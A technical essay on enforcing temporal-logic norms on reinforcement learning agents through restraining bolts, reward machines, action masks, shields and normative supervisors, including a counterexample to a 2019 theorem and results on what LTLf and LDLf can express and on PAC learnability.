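The bolt has the missing information and can use some of it to help the agent. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) had already described a problem with rewarding whole sequences, which is that the reward comes as a "surprise" at the end. It suggested monitors that give early rewards to guide the agent. The 2019 bolt did this by tracking the progress of its automata and giving part of the reward in advance. A bolt could also compute a synthetic record for every automaton state. The agent's software would then no longer be a complete black box, because it would have to accept several records per step.

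### The theorem and its proof

The main result, Theorem 6 of the 2019 paper, reduces learning with a restraining bolt to ordinary reinforcement learning on pairs ⟨q, s⟩ of automaton state and agent state. According to the theorem, an optimal policy for this small problem is also optimal for the agent with its bolt, even compared with policies that remember the whole sequence of pairs. The agent can therefore use Q-learning or any similar method unchanged.

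The proof first puts the labels back into the state, which gives a decision process over pairs ⟨s, ℓ⟩ with history-dependent rewards. This step assumes that the probabilities of the next agent state and label depend only on the current agent state, label and action. De Giacomo and colleagues call this assumption loose, because one can add fluents to the label until it holds. The proof then adds the automata, which gives an equivalent MDP with states ⟨q, s, ℓ⟩ by the theorem of Brafman and colleagues.

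The last step removes ℓ again. The value of a policy in this MDP satisfies the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of its possible successors:

v(q, s, ℓ) = Σ P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) [ R(q, s, a, q′, s′) + γ v(q′, s′, ℓ′) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states, and *a* is the policy's action in ⟨q, s⟩. R, the agent's own reward plus the bolt's, does not depend on ℓ. De Giacomo and colleagues observe that one can compute q′ from q and ℓ′ without knowing ℓ, and conclude that P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) equals P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a). Nothing on the right-hand side of the value equation then depends on ℓ, so the value depends only on q and s. Summing over ℓ′ leaves the Bellman equation of an MDP whose states are the pairs ⟨q, s⟩.

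### A gap in the proof

That conclusion does not follow. The objection and the counterexample below are new and do not come from any of the papers discussed here. The probability in the Bellman equation is a product of two factors:

P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(s′, ℓ′ | s, ℓ, a) × [1 if q′ = δ(q, ℓ′), and 0 otherwise]

The observation about q′ applies to the second factor, but the first still contains ℓ, because the next reading of the bolt's sensors can depend on the present one. The step is therefore valid only if, given the automaton state, the agent state and the action, the probabilities of the next agent state and the next label do not depend on the present label.

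Here is a case where it does make a difference. An agent starts in a state where its action has no effect. After this first step, a hidden bit takes the value 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. From then on the agent is always in the same state and has two actions. Action A makes the fluent *b* true if the bit is 1, and action B makes it true if the bit is 0. The bolt's formula is "eventually *b*". The agent receives a reward of 1 when *b* first becomes true, which ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. The label includes the bit as one of the extra fluents that the proof allows, but the bit does not appear in the formula.

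Until it succeeds, the agent receives the same pair ⟨q, s⟩ at every choice. A deterministic policy that depends only on this pair always chooses A or always chooses B, so it never succeeds in half of all episodes. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate. If A fails, the bit must be 0, so B succeeds on the next step. This policy has value 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step also does better than a fixed choice. Its value V satisfies V = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 0.91.

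| Policy | Value from the first real choice |
|---|---|
| Alternate between A and B | 0.95 |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | 0.91 |
| Always choose the same action | 0.5 |

According to the theorem, the best policy based on ⟨q, s⟩ does as well as the best one with memory, but here it earns little more than half as much. The proof fails because it requires a policy's value not to depend on ℓ, whereas the policy "always A" has value 1 if the bit is 1 and value 0 if it is 0. An earlier lemma has the same fault. It considers only policies without memory "without loss of generality", which is legitimate when a policy has access to the full state of an MDP, but these policies have no access to ℓ.

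The small MDP on pairs also gives a wrong estimate of what the agent will earn. Averaging over the two values of the bit makes each action appear to succeed half the time at every step, whatever happened before. Always choosing A then appears to be worth 0.91, but it earns 0.5.

A learning agent would not settle on one action in this world either. Suppose it prefers A and picks a random action on 20% of its steps, the rate in the 2019 experiments, so that it takes A 90% of the time. Episodes with bit 1 end almost at once, while in those with bit 0 the agent keeps trying A and failing. Over many episodes, only 10% of the attempts with A succeed, against 90% of those with B. The agent's estimates therefore shift towards B, and once it prefers B, they shift back towards A for the same reason.

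### Later statements of the theorem

The 2020 paper by the same four authors restates the theorem without the missing condition and cites the 2019 paper for the proof. It says that the method finds only policies without memory but that this does not prevent it from finding an optimal one, which is false in the counterexample.

A few years later, De Giacomo, Favorito and Patrizi returned to the subject in *Regular Clocks for Temporal Task Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, which adds a clock that determines the steps at which the monitor reads its fluents. The paper's first theorem on learning keeps the present label in the agent's state and is sound. The next theorem uses the 2019 argument to drop the label, again without the condition.

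*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) adapts the older results to monitors that output graded rewards. It proves that policies without memory are enough on the product of the monitor and the MDP. That product contains the MDP's entire state, so the paper's proof does not need the faulty step.

### Guests who change seats

Reward machines meet the condition automatically when the agent observes the full state of its MDP, because the labelling function then computes the next label from the agent's state, its action and its next state. The trader's bolt meets it under the mild assumption that publication is equally likely on every step of a ban. The agent's own actions determine *i* and *t*, so only publication could violate the condition, and under this assumption the present label adds no information about whether publication comes next. The probability of publication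 may differ between *free* and *restricted*, because the agent receives the automaton state.

The best-known example in the 2019 paper is a robot waiter at a cocktail party. The robot senses its own position and the locations of people, drinks and snacks, and earns a reward for each delivery. It cannot recognise individuals or remember who has received what. The bolt requires the robot to serve exactly one drink and one snack to every guest, and no alcohol to minors. The bolt therefore has fluents for each guest's identity, age and what they have received, and De Giacomo and colleagues suggest that a commercial face-recognition service could supply them.

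In this set-up the guests sit at tables in known, fixed positions, which allows the robot to learn the rule. If the minor always sits at the left-hand table, then wine delivered there always breaks the rule, and the robot can learn to avoid that delivery without any notion of age. Suppose instead that a minor and an adult choose their seats at random each evening. The robot receives the same pair ⟨q, s⟩ under both seating plans, so it cannot tell who is a minor. It can take wine to one table and break the rule on half of all evenings, or serve soft drinks to everyone.

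The bolt's sensors register the minor's seat all along, but the automaton state does not include it. The smallest automaton for the rule does not need the seating plan, since the label after each delivery will show who received the drink. The agent does need the plan, to predict the consequences of a delivery beforehand. When the automaton registers the breach, the agent learns who the minor was.

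Under the original definition, a designer can repair this by adding a pair whose formula is true whenever the guest at the left-hand table is a minor, with a reward of 0. The pair does not change the total reward, but the agent now receives the state of one more automaton, which reveals the seating plan. In the counterexample, a similar pair for the hidden bit would raise the best value from 0.95 to 1. The repair works only if someone notices which facts the agent needs and a sensor can detect them. It also discloses those facts to the agent, which may matter if they are confidential.

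### The experiments of 2019 and 2020

De Giacomo and colleagues first reported results for the bolt in three simulated settings. The agents learned with Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. An episode ended when the agent satisfied the formula, could no longer satisfy it, or reached a maximum number of actions. The times below are limits on runs of simple, unoptimized Python programs, set so that each run would find a policy consistent with the rule, though not necessarily an optimal one.

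| Setting | Agent | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, 4 × 6 bricks | moves and fires | 5 minutes |
| Breakout, 4 × 5 bricks | moves only | 1 hour |
| Sapientino, two cells per colour | moves in all four directions | 3 minutes |
| Sapientino, three cells per colour | turns and drives | 1 hour |
| Cocktail party | robot waiter | 3 minutes |

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent sensed the positions of the paddle and ball and the ball's direction, and earned a reward for each brick. The bolt's fluents recorded which bricks were still present, and the bolt required the agent to clear the columns from left to right. The score was the number of columns cleared in the right order. One agent could only move the paddle, and another could also shoot bricks directly. Both learned to follow the order under the same bolt, with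 different policies.

Sapientino is an educational game in which a small robot visits coloured cells on a 5 × 7 grid and beeps to announce each visit. The grid has three cells of each of seven colours. The agent sensed only its position and orientation, while the bolt's fluents gave the colour of the current cell and whether the robot had just beeped. One bolt required the robot to visit two cells of each colour, with the colours in a fixed order, and the other required all three. The agents reached scores of 14 and 21, which correspond to two and three cells of each colour.

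At the cocktail party, the robot had to deliver one drink and one snack to each of two guests. After about one minute of training, it completed all four deliveries while following the rule. The 2020 paper added results for ten tasks in a Minecraft-like grid similar to the one in the reward-machine experiments. Training took 5 minutes for the agent that could move in all directions and 15 minutes for the one that had to turn and drive. Neither agent needed a new state representation or learning algorithm.

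Sapientino meets the theorem's condition, since the colour of a cell depends only on its position. Breakout does not meet it, because whether the ball bounces or flies on depends on which bricks remain, and the agent does not sense bricks. The automaton has to follow the order of the columns, but it does not have to record every brick. The agents still learned the rule, so learning can succeed even when the condition fails and the theorem gives no guarantee. Using the rewards of up to 100 steps in each update probably helped, because the updates then relied less on the estimated value of the next pair.

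These experiments are good evidence that an agent can learn a rule about things it cannot sense. Like the reward-machine experiments, they are weaker evidence that it will follow the rule reliably. The plots show the average reward during training and the score of the best policy found so far, but not the number of breaches. No setting offered the agent a large gain for breaking the rule.

### What the bolt guarantees

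Even when the condition holds, the theorem guarantees only the highest expected total of ordinary reward and bolt reward, so an agent with a bolt can still break the rule during and after training. De Giacomo and colleagues write in passing that a policy will generally satisfy the specifications after enough training, but in their conclusion they do not promise that the agent will always satisfy the rules at either stage.

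The bolt is meant to make the agent comply as far as possible, partly because the rule may be impossible for the agent to follow. The bolt's designers choose its fluents and formulas without reference to the agent's abilities, so a formula may require something that no sequence of the agent's actions can bring about.

The other reason is the size of the penalty for a breach. According to De Giacomo and colleagues, the bolt's designers need to know only the order of magnitude of the agent's rewards to scale their own, but their paper does not cover how to choose the right scale. Knowing the order of magnitude is not always enough. In the earlier example, a penalty of 5 for the trader is of the right order but less than the 5.36 needed. Designers who treat the agent as a black box may not know how large its gains can become.

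A model checker, a program that searches a formal model for violations, can check whether a trained policy obeys the rule, but only if someone first models how the agent's actions change the bolt's fluents. The restraining bolt was designed to work without this link between the agent's description of the world and the bolt's.

### Blocking actions instead of pricing them

Other methods remove forbidden actions before the agent can choose them. The simplest is an action mask, a list of the actions available in each situation. For the trader, a mask can remove "buy" whenever the automaton is in *restricted*. If the sensors are right and buying is the only way to trade, the agent never breaks the ban, even during training and however large the profit. The mask can also use facts the agent never receives. A mask connected to the waiter's face-recognition service could block wine for a minor wherever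 the minor sits.

The drawback of masking is that someone has to know the effect of an action before the agent takes it. This is easy for "buy", which always makes *t* true. In Breakout, the breach occurs when the ball clears a column out of order, some time after the paddle movement that caused it. A mask that checks only the next step will miss that movement.

Shields address this by looking ahead. In Alshiekh and colleagues' 2018 method, a program computes the shield before the agent starts operating and excludes actions that could lead to an unavoidable violation. Neufeld (2022) explains in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* that the program needs a specification in temporal logic and an abstraction of the environment. If the abstraction covers everything the environment can do, the shield provides the hard guarantee that the bolt lacks. Such an abstraction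 may be hard to obtain for a trading floor or a party, whereas the bolt doesn't need one.

*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) describes a normative supervisor that checks actions while the agent runs. The supervisor translates the current situation and the rules into a logic of obligations and permissions. A theorem prover then derives which actions the rules forbid, and the agent chooses among the rest. If every action would break a rule, the supervisor selects those it counts as least damaging. The designers can change the rules at any time without retraining the agent.

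One test of the supervisor used the video game Pac-Man, with a rule against eating ghosts. Without the supervisor, a trained agent that earned points for eating ghosts ate an average of 1.74 per game. With it, the agent ate an average of 0.043, and its win rate hardly changed, from 90.9% to 90.7%. The theorem prover took an average of 1.1 milliseconds per decision and at most 97 milliseconds. Nearly all the remaining violations occurred when the agent was trapped between two edible ghosts and had no move that obeyed the rule.

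The supervisor does not plan ahead, so it could not keep the agent out of such traps. Neufeld and colleagues tried adding a rule against entering cells with the special pellets that make ghosts edible. The agent then ate no ghosts, but it won only 13.9% of its games. Its policy had been trained without the supervisor and kept recommending moves that were now forbidden. When the agent fell back on its second choice, it sometimes stood still until a ghost caught it. Filters also depend on correct predictions. In an early test with a rule that protected only the blue ghost, the agent ate that ghost after a permitted move. The agent had moved onto a special pellet, which made the ghost edible at once, and the ghost moved into the same cell.

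Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, attributes these problems to the separation of supervisor and agent, because an agent that learns without the rules cannot learn to avoid situations where compliance is impossible. In her 2022 work, the supervisor therefore evaluates actions during training and penalizes forbidden ones instead of removing them, much as a restraining bolt would. The 2024 paper also replaces repeated calls to the theorem prover with a function that stores the prover's results, which made training much faster.

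The trader could combine both approaches. If the mask on purchases is in place during training and the agent receives the automaton state, the agent learns the best policy among the lawful ones. Before it opens a confidential file, it can then consider that it will be unable to buy until the company publishes.

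## Which rules a finite automaton can express, compared with temporal logic

Reward machines, restraining bolts and masks all need the rule stated exactly, either as a table of moves or as formulas in LTLf or LDLf. These notations differ in which rules they can express, and some everyday rules can't be expressed in any of them.

### The trader's rule as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) with operators that refer to later steps. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs and defined it over infinite traces. LTLf uses the same formulas for finite traces, such as the episodes of a learning agent. The temporal operators work as follows:

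| Operator | Usual symbol | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| next φ | X φ | there is a next step and φ is true there |
| φ until ψ | φ U ψ | ψ is true now or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that |
| φ release ψ | φ R ψ | ψ is true up to and including the first step where φ is true, or to the end if φ never is |
| eventually φ | F φ | φ is true now or at some later step |
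| always φ | G φ | φ is true now and at every later step |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the first step. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) takes only "next" and "until" as basic temporal operators and defines the others from them. "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", "always φ" for "¬ eventually ¬φ", and "φ release ψ" for "¬(¬φ until ¬ψ)".

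With *i* for receiving the information, *p* for publication and *t* for a trade, this formula is true of exactly the traces that contain a breach of the inside-information rule:

eventually (i ∧ (¬p until t))

The formula is true if the agent receives the information at some step and then trades before the company publishes it. The trace {i}, {}, {t}, {p} satisfies the formula, but {i}, {}, {p}, {t} does not, because the company publishes before the agent trades. Negating the formula gives the condition for obeying the rule, always (¬i ∨ (p release ¬t)). Here "release" forbids trading up to and including the step of publication, so a trade on that step is still a breach, as in the automaton's table.

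Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, use the same pattern for any duty to maintain some condition until a deadline. Such a formula describes when someone breaks a norm and does not express the obligation itself. It also fixes the timing conventions. Under the formula above, an agent that receives the information on the day of publication may trade the next day. The stricter convention, under which only a later publication lifts the ban, needs one more operator: eventually (i ∧ (t ∨ next (¬p until t))).

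Both formulas stay true after a breach, just as the automaton stays in the state *violated*. To penalize each forbidden trade only once, the designer can use *last*, an abbreviation for "¬ next true", which holds only at the final step of a trace. A bolt evaluates its formulas on the trace so far, so *last* marks the present step. The formula eventually (i ∧ (¬p until (t ∧ last))) is therefore true only at the step of a forbidden trade.

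LTLf has no operator for repeating a pattern. LDLf adds one by building regular expressions into the formulas. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true at a step if some stretch of the trace that starts there matches the expression ρ, and φ is true where the stretch ends. Its counterpart [ρ]φ requires φ at the end of every matching stretch. Designers build the expressions from these parts:

- A formula without temporal operators matches one step at which it is true.
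- ρ₁; ρ₂ matches ρ₁ followed by ρ₂.
- ρ₁ + ρ₂ matches either of the two.
- ρ* matches any number of repetitions of ρ, including none.
- φ? tests whether φ is true at the current step without moving on.

In this notation "next φ" becomes ⟨true⟩φ and "eventually φ" becomes ⟨true*⟩φ. The trader's breach becomes ⟨true*; i?; (¬p)*⟩t, which means that after any number of steps the agent receives the information, any number of steps then pass without publication, and the agent then trades.

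### What each logic can express

De Giacomo and Vardi rank both logics by expressive power, using a scale that logicians and automata theorists had worked out decades earlier. LTLf can express exactly the same sets of finite traces as first-order logic, whose formulas can refer to individual steps, their order and their labels. A first-order version of the trader's breach requires a step *x* with *i* and a step *y* with *t*, where *y* is at or after *x* and no step from *x* up to but not including *y* has *p*. The sets of traces that LTLf can express are also exactly the star-free languages, which can be written with union, sequence and complement ("everything except") but without the repetition star.

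LDLf can express strictly more than LTLf. It matches monadic second-order logic, which can also refer to sets of steps. For example, a formula can require a trace to have an even number of steps by requiring that some set contain the first step and every other step after it, but not the last. This logic defines exactly the regular languages, which are those that a DFA can recognise. They include every star-free language and also some languages that are not star-free, which LTLf cannot express.

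Reward machines are as expressive as LDLf. Toro Icarte and colleagues explain that a machine with a single state can express any reward that depends only on the current step. With more states, the reward can also depend on the history, provided that finitely many regular expressions can sort the histories. No reward machine can express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has visited a place, if that number has no limit.

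### From a reward machine to formulas and back

One can turn any simple reward machine into a list of formulas and rewards for a restraining bolt. For each nonzero reward *r* in the machine's table, a DFA can recognise the traces whose last label makes the machine output *r*. The DFA follows the machine's moves and stores the latest output in its state, and its final states are those where this output is *r*. Every DFA has an equivalent regular expression ρ. The LDLf formula ⟨ρ⟩end, where *end* is true only when no labels are left, is true of exactly the traces that match ρ in full. The pair (⟨ρ⟩end, *r*) goes on the list. At most one formula on the list is true at any step, so the bolt's total reward at each step equals the machine's output.

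The opposite direction starts from the DFAs that De Giacomo and colleagues build from the formulas. The reward machine has one state for each combination ⟨q₁, …, qₘ⟩ of DFA states. Its reward for a label is the sum of the rewards rᵢ whose DFAs move to a final state on that label.

Translating a reward machine into a formula and back can add states, as the trader's machine shows. A machine that penalizes every forbidden trade and keeps running needs only two states, *free* and *restricted*. The smallest DFA for the matching formula, the one above with *last*, has four states, because it has to record both whether the ban is in force and whether the latest step was a breach. Translating the formula back gives a reward machine with four states. Merging equivalent states then reduces it to two.

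Restraining bolts with LDLf formulas can express exactly the same rewards as simple reward machines if both read the same labels. Bolts limited to LTLf can express fewer rewards, and adding more formulas does not change this. The set of traces that earn a given total can be defined by combining the formulas with "and", "or" and "not", and a single LTLf formula can already express any such combination. Only general reward machines, whose rewards can depend on more than the label, can express more than LDLf bolts.

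### Every second transaction

Suppose a bank has to audit every second transaction and may do as it likes with the others. Let *x* stand for a transaction and *a* for an audit of it. A DFA needs three states: "the next one is free", "audit the next one" and "violated". With *n* short for ¬x, an LDLf formula for the breach is

⟨(n*; x; n*; x)*; n*; x; n*⟩(x ∧ ¬a)

The expression skips over an odd number of transactions, and the rest of the formula requires the next one to lack an audit.

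No LTLf formula can do this. Suppose a trace has *n* audited transactions in a row, followed by one without an audit. The last transaction breaks the rule if *n* is odd and is allowed if *n* is even. The truth value of an LTLf formula depends only on the current and later steps, so at each step of such a trace it depends only on how many audited transactions remain. A formula without temporal operators has the same value at every audited transaction. "Next" takes its value from one step further on, so each "next" can increase by one the number of remaining transactions needed before the value becomes constant. "Until" does not increase this number, because once the values of φ and ψ are constant, "φ until ψ" is true if ψ is, false if neither is, and otherwise the same as one step further on. A formula with *k* nested "nexts" therefore has the same value for every *n* above *k*, so it cannot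 be correct for both odd and even *n*.

The cause is a cycle in the automaton. An audited transaction moves it from "the next one is free" to "audit the next one", and another moves it back. In 1971 McNaughton and Papert proved that a regular language is star-free exactly when its smallest DFA has no cycle in which repeating the same input takes it through two or more states and back to the first. Star-free languages are therefore also called counter-free.

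LTLf cannot express the rule because the bank may also audit the other transactions. If the bank were forbidden to audit them, each transaction would have to differ from the one before in whether it is audited, and LTLf could express this by comparing neighbours. De Giacomo and Vardi accordingly say that LTLf cannot express alternation between two conditions when both can hold at once.

A better label can also solve the problem. If the bank's ledger numbers the transactions, a sensor can report whether the current number is even, and an LTLf formula then only has to require an audit of every even-numbered transaction. The rules a logic can express therefore depend on what the labelling function has already computed.

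### Counting without a limit

No finite automaton can express the rule "Never repay more loans than you have taken out" if the number of loans has no upper limit. Suppose a DFA with *n* states could. The *n* + 1 traces that consist only of 0, 1, 2, …, *n* loans outnumber the states, so two of them, with *j* loans and a larger number *k*, must lead to the same state. If *k* repayments follow each, the trace with *k* loans obeys the rule and the trace with *j* loans breaks it, but the DFA must accept both or reject both. With a limit of 50 outstanding loans, 52 states are enough, one for each number from 0 to 50 and one for a violation.

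*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the reward machine. A move can raise or lower a counter, and which move the machine makes can depend on whether a counter is zero. One ordinary state and one counter are enough for the loan rule. Each loan adds 1, each repayment subtracts 1, and a repayment when the counter is zero leads to a violation. In the paper's example, the agent must visit the letter A some number of times, then B, and then C exactly as often as A. With two counters, such a machine can simulate any computer program.

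The counter makes the machine short, but the agent still has to learn what to do for each counter value. Bester and colleagues therefore limit the length of an episode. If an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and each step allows at most one loan, the counter has 1,001 possible values, and the agent's table can be about 1,001 times as large as without it. An ordinary reward machine with a state for each value could enforce the same rule in such episodes, so the practical benefit of the counter is that nobody has to write those states out.

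A stack, which is a list that can be changed only at the top, suits rules about order, such as a rule that an agent borrowing from two lenders must repay the most recent loan first. In *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025) add a stack to the reward machine. Each loan puts the lender's name on top of the stack, and a repayment is lawful only if it goes to the lender named there. After 20 loans, there are 2²⁰ possible stacks, about a million. Counters would not avoid this growth. Varricchione and colleagues show that for a similar task, in which the agent must repeat a sequence backwards, any counter machine needs exponentially many combinations of counter values.

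They shrink the agent's table by showing the agent only the top *k* symbols of the stack. With *k* = 1, the borrower sees the first lender, the second lender or an empty stack, which is all it needs to make the next repayment lawfully. In their maze example, an agent has to find a treasure and return by the same path, and it can likewise work out which way to go from the top symbol. The agent can do as well as it would with the full stack if the hidden part never affects the value of a state or the best action there. The hidden part might matter for the borrower, because a long list of debts could be a reason not to borrow again.

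Other rules have to carry data from one event to a later one. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) builds reward machines from a language whose variables store values from events. One of its example specifications requires an agent that has moved north some distance to move the same distance south next. A single specification for the trader could cover all companies by storing a company's name, though the number of situations the agent has to learn about would still grow with the number of secrets. In the paper's experiments, agents that received the monitor's state learned tasks that depend on history more effectively than agents trained with an earlier system that hid it.

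### Reports without an end

A norm might require a trading firm to keep reporting to the regulator forever, at no fixed interval. No finite trace can settle whether the firm complies, because whatever it has done so far, it could still keep reporting from then on or stop for good. The natural formula is "always eventually *report*", but De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on finite traces it means only that *report* is true at the last step. The formula requires a report at or after every step, and at the last step only that step remains. "Eventually always *report*" has the same meaning on a finite trace.

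On infinite traces the two formulas differ, and their automata need a different acceptance condition. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if the run visits a final state infinitely often. A Büchi automaton for "always eventually *report*" needs only two states, "just reported", which is final, and "waiting". No deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise "eventually always *report*". Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, use deterministic Rabin automata, which can. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs of state sets. It accepts if, for at least one pair, the run visits some state of one set infinitely often and every state of the other only finitely often. Deterministic Rabin automata recognise exactly the ω-regular languages, which are the infinite-trace counterpart of the regular languages and include everything LTL can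 express.

A regulator can avoid the problem by setting a deadline. The rule "Never go 30 days in a row without a report" needs only an ordinary DFA with 31 states, one for each number of consecutive days without a report from 0 to 29 and one for a violation. The inside-information rule needs no deadline, because a forbidden trade is a breach whatever happens afterwards.

### Like customers alike

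A lender must give the same answer to customers with the same financial record, wherever they live. Suppose each run of the lending agent deals with one customer, and all the customers have the same record. An agent that grants every loan can produce the labels {north, granted} and {south, granted}, and one that refuses every loan can produce {north, refused} and {south, refused}. Both policies are fair. A third policy discriminates by granting loans in the north and refusing them in the south. Its possible labels are {north, granted} and {south, refused}, each of which also occurs under one of the fair policies. Any automaton that accepts every run of the two fair policies must therefore accept every run of the discriminatory one.

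A rule against discrimination concerns the relation between traces, which makes it what computer scientists call a hyperproperty. LTLf, LDLf and LTL cannot express it because their formulas are evaluated on one trace at a time. Adding a counter or a stack to an automaton does not help, because the automaton still reads only one trace at a time. To detect a breach, someone has to compare runs, for example by giving the agent two applications that differ only in the address.

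If an agent serves many customers in a single run, an automaton can partly check whether the agent treats customers of the same type alike. With ten types of customer, it can store for each type whether the agent has granted, refused or not yet decided a loan, which takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. It can then detect the first decision that differs from an earlier one for the same type. But it cannot tell how the agent would have treated a type of customer that never applied.

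### How many states a formula needs

An automaton that expresses a rule may have to be very large. The usual translation of an LTLf formula first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several possible moves for the same label and accepts if any of its runs does. This automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. The equivalent DFA has to track every state the nondeterministic automaton could be in, which can make it exponentially larger again.

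The formula for "*p* held at the tenth step from the end" is eventually (*p* ∧ next … next *last*), with nine "nexts". A nondeterministic automaton needs only 11 states, because it can guess which step is the tenth from the end and count from there. A DFA has to record whether *p* held at each of the last ten steps, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. No smaller DFA works, because any two different records differ at some step, and the correct verdicts differ if both runs continue until that step is the tenth from the end.

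Here the DFA is exponentially larger than the formula. For a doubly exponential case, suppose the agent receives codes of *n* bits, one bit per step, and the last code has to match an earlier one. A formula can compare the codes bit by bit, and its length grows only with the square of *n*. But the DFA has to store which of the 2ⁿ codes have occurred, and there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of codes. For five-bit codes, that is 2³², about 4.3 billion. De Giacomo and colleagues cite this kind of growth as a reason not to design the automaton states by hand.

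*Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* shows that, in the worst case, computing a DFA from a formula that refers only to the past takes exponentially less computation than computing one from an LTLf or LDLf formula, because the past formula can be evaluated backwards from the end of the trace. A past-only logic, like the one that Bacchus and colleagues used in 1996, suits the trader's rule, which the agent breaches if it trades now and the information has not been published since the agent received it. It does not shrink the DFA for the rule about the tenth step from the end, which needs 1,024 states however the rule is written.

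Common norms are far from these extremes. Neufeld and colleagues give formulas for three kinds of breach. The smallest DFA has two states if the norm requires something at the same step as its trigger, and three if the agent must maintain a condition until a deadline or achieve something before one. Exact distances in time make automata large, but "*p* held at some point in the last ten steps" needs only 11 states, because the automaton can count the steps since the latest *p*. Laws and contracts usually set time limits in this second form.

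The worst case matters more to a designer who wants a guarantee in advance. De Giacomo and Vardi (2015) prove in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* that finding a strategy that satisfies a formula whatever the environment does is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. A learning agent avoids part of this computation because it only handles the automaton states it reaches, but it gives up the guarantee.

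### Learning a rule that never expires

A learning agent always has finite experience, while an LTL formula can depend on an infinite future. The standard guarantee for learning from limited experience is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. A PAC algorithm finds a policy within a chosen distance of the best one, with a chosen probability, after a number of steps calculable in advance. The calculation may use the numbers of states and actions, but not the unknown transition probabilities.

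Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL objective is learnable in this sense if and only if a fixed number of initial steps is always enough to determine whether a trace satisfies it. "*a* is true for the first two steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach *h*" and "never reach *q*" do not.

Their example has two possible environments. In one, the first action leads to the goal *h* with a small probability *p*, and the second leads to the trap *q* with the same probability. In the other, the actions are swapped. If an action leads to neither, the agent can try again. Repeating the right action for ever reaches the goal with certainty, while repeating the wrong one never reaches it. But if *p* is one in a million, 10,000 attempts have only about a 1% chance of producing either outcome, and until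 one occurs the agent can only guess which action is right. For any fixed number of attempts, *p* can be so small that the agent will probably still be guessing at the end.

Even a plain prohibition such as the trader's is therefore not PAC-learnable if it applies forever. It is PAC-learnable if it covers only one year of 250 trading days, because 250 steps are enough to determine whether the agent has broken it. Rules that apply forever can also have a PAC guarantee if the designer knows something about the environment, such as the smallest nonzero transition probability.

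Discounted reward does have PAC guarantees, because events far in the future hardly affect the total. In Yang and colleagues' example, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, *p* at one in a million and γ = 0.99, always taking the right action has a discounted value of only about 0.0001. An algorithm that picks the wrong action is still very close to the discounted optimum, although it will never reach the goal.

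Discounting can also reverse the order of two policies. Suppose a shortcut reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails permanently, while a safe route always takes 20 steps. With γ = 0.99, the shortcut is worth 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89 and the safe route 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so the agent takes the shortcut. With γ = 0.999, the safe route has the higher value, but a long enough safe route would reverse the order again. Discounting also shrinks the penalties for late breaches. At γ = 0.95, a penalty of 1,000 that is 100 steps away counts for only 5.9 now, so the agent would accept an extra gain of 6 now even if it made that breach certain.

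Alur and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, show that some LTL objectives have no equivalent reward machine with discounted reward, even for a fixed environment. They also show that when the transition probabilities are unknown, no robust translation into discounted reward exists even for reaching a goal or avoiding a danger.

Le and colleagues replaced the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step, which also needs memory for some rules. For example, a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once drives the same loop forever after its visit as a car that never stops for petrol, so any reward based only on the current step gives both the same average. A reward machine with the states "none", "one" and "more than one" can give a reward of 1 per step only in the state "one", so only a car that obeys the rule gets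 an average of 1. Le and colleagues proved that every ω-regular objective can be translated into a reward machine in this way, and that an agent can learn optimal policies in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1.

Their reward machines read the agent's states and actions directly. Alur and colleagues had proved that no such translation exists for machines that read only labels. This result also applies to a restraining bolt, unless its labels reveal the agent's state and action.

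Researchers have since found more direct methods. These focus on maximizing the probability of reaching a set of target states, because every LTL objective reduces to this problem on a suitable product of automaton and MDP. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) substitutes a guess for the missing information about the environment. At stage *k* it assumes that no nonzero transition probability is below 1/2ᵏ, and it halves its permitted error and its permitted chance of failure at every stage. If the smallest nonzero probability is one in a million, the assumption is correct from stage 20 onwards. With probability 1, the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies. But the stage at which this happens depends on the unknown environment, so there is no way to calculate when to stop training.

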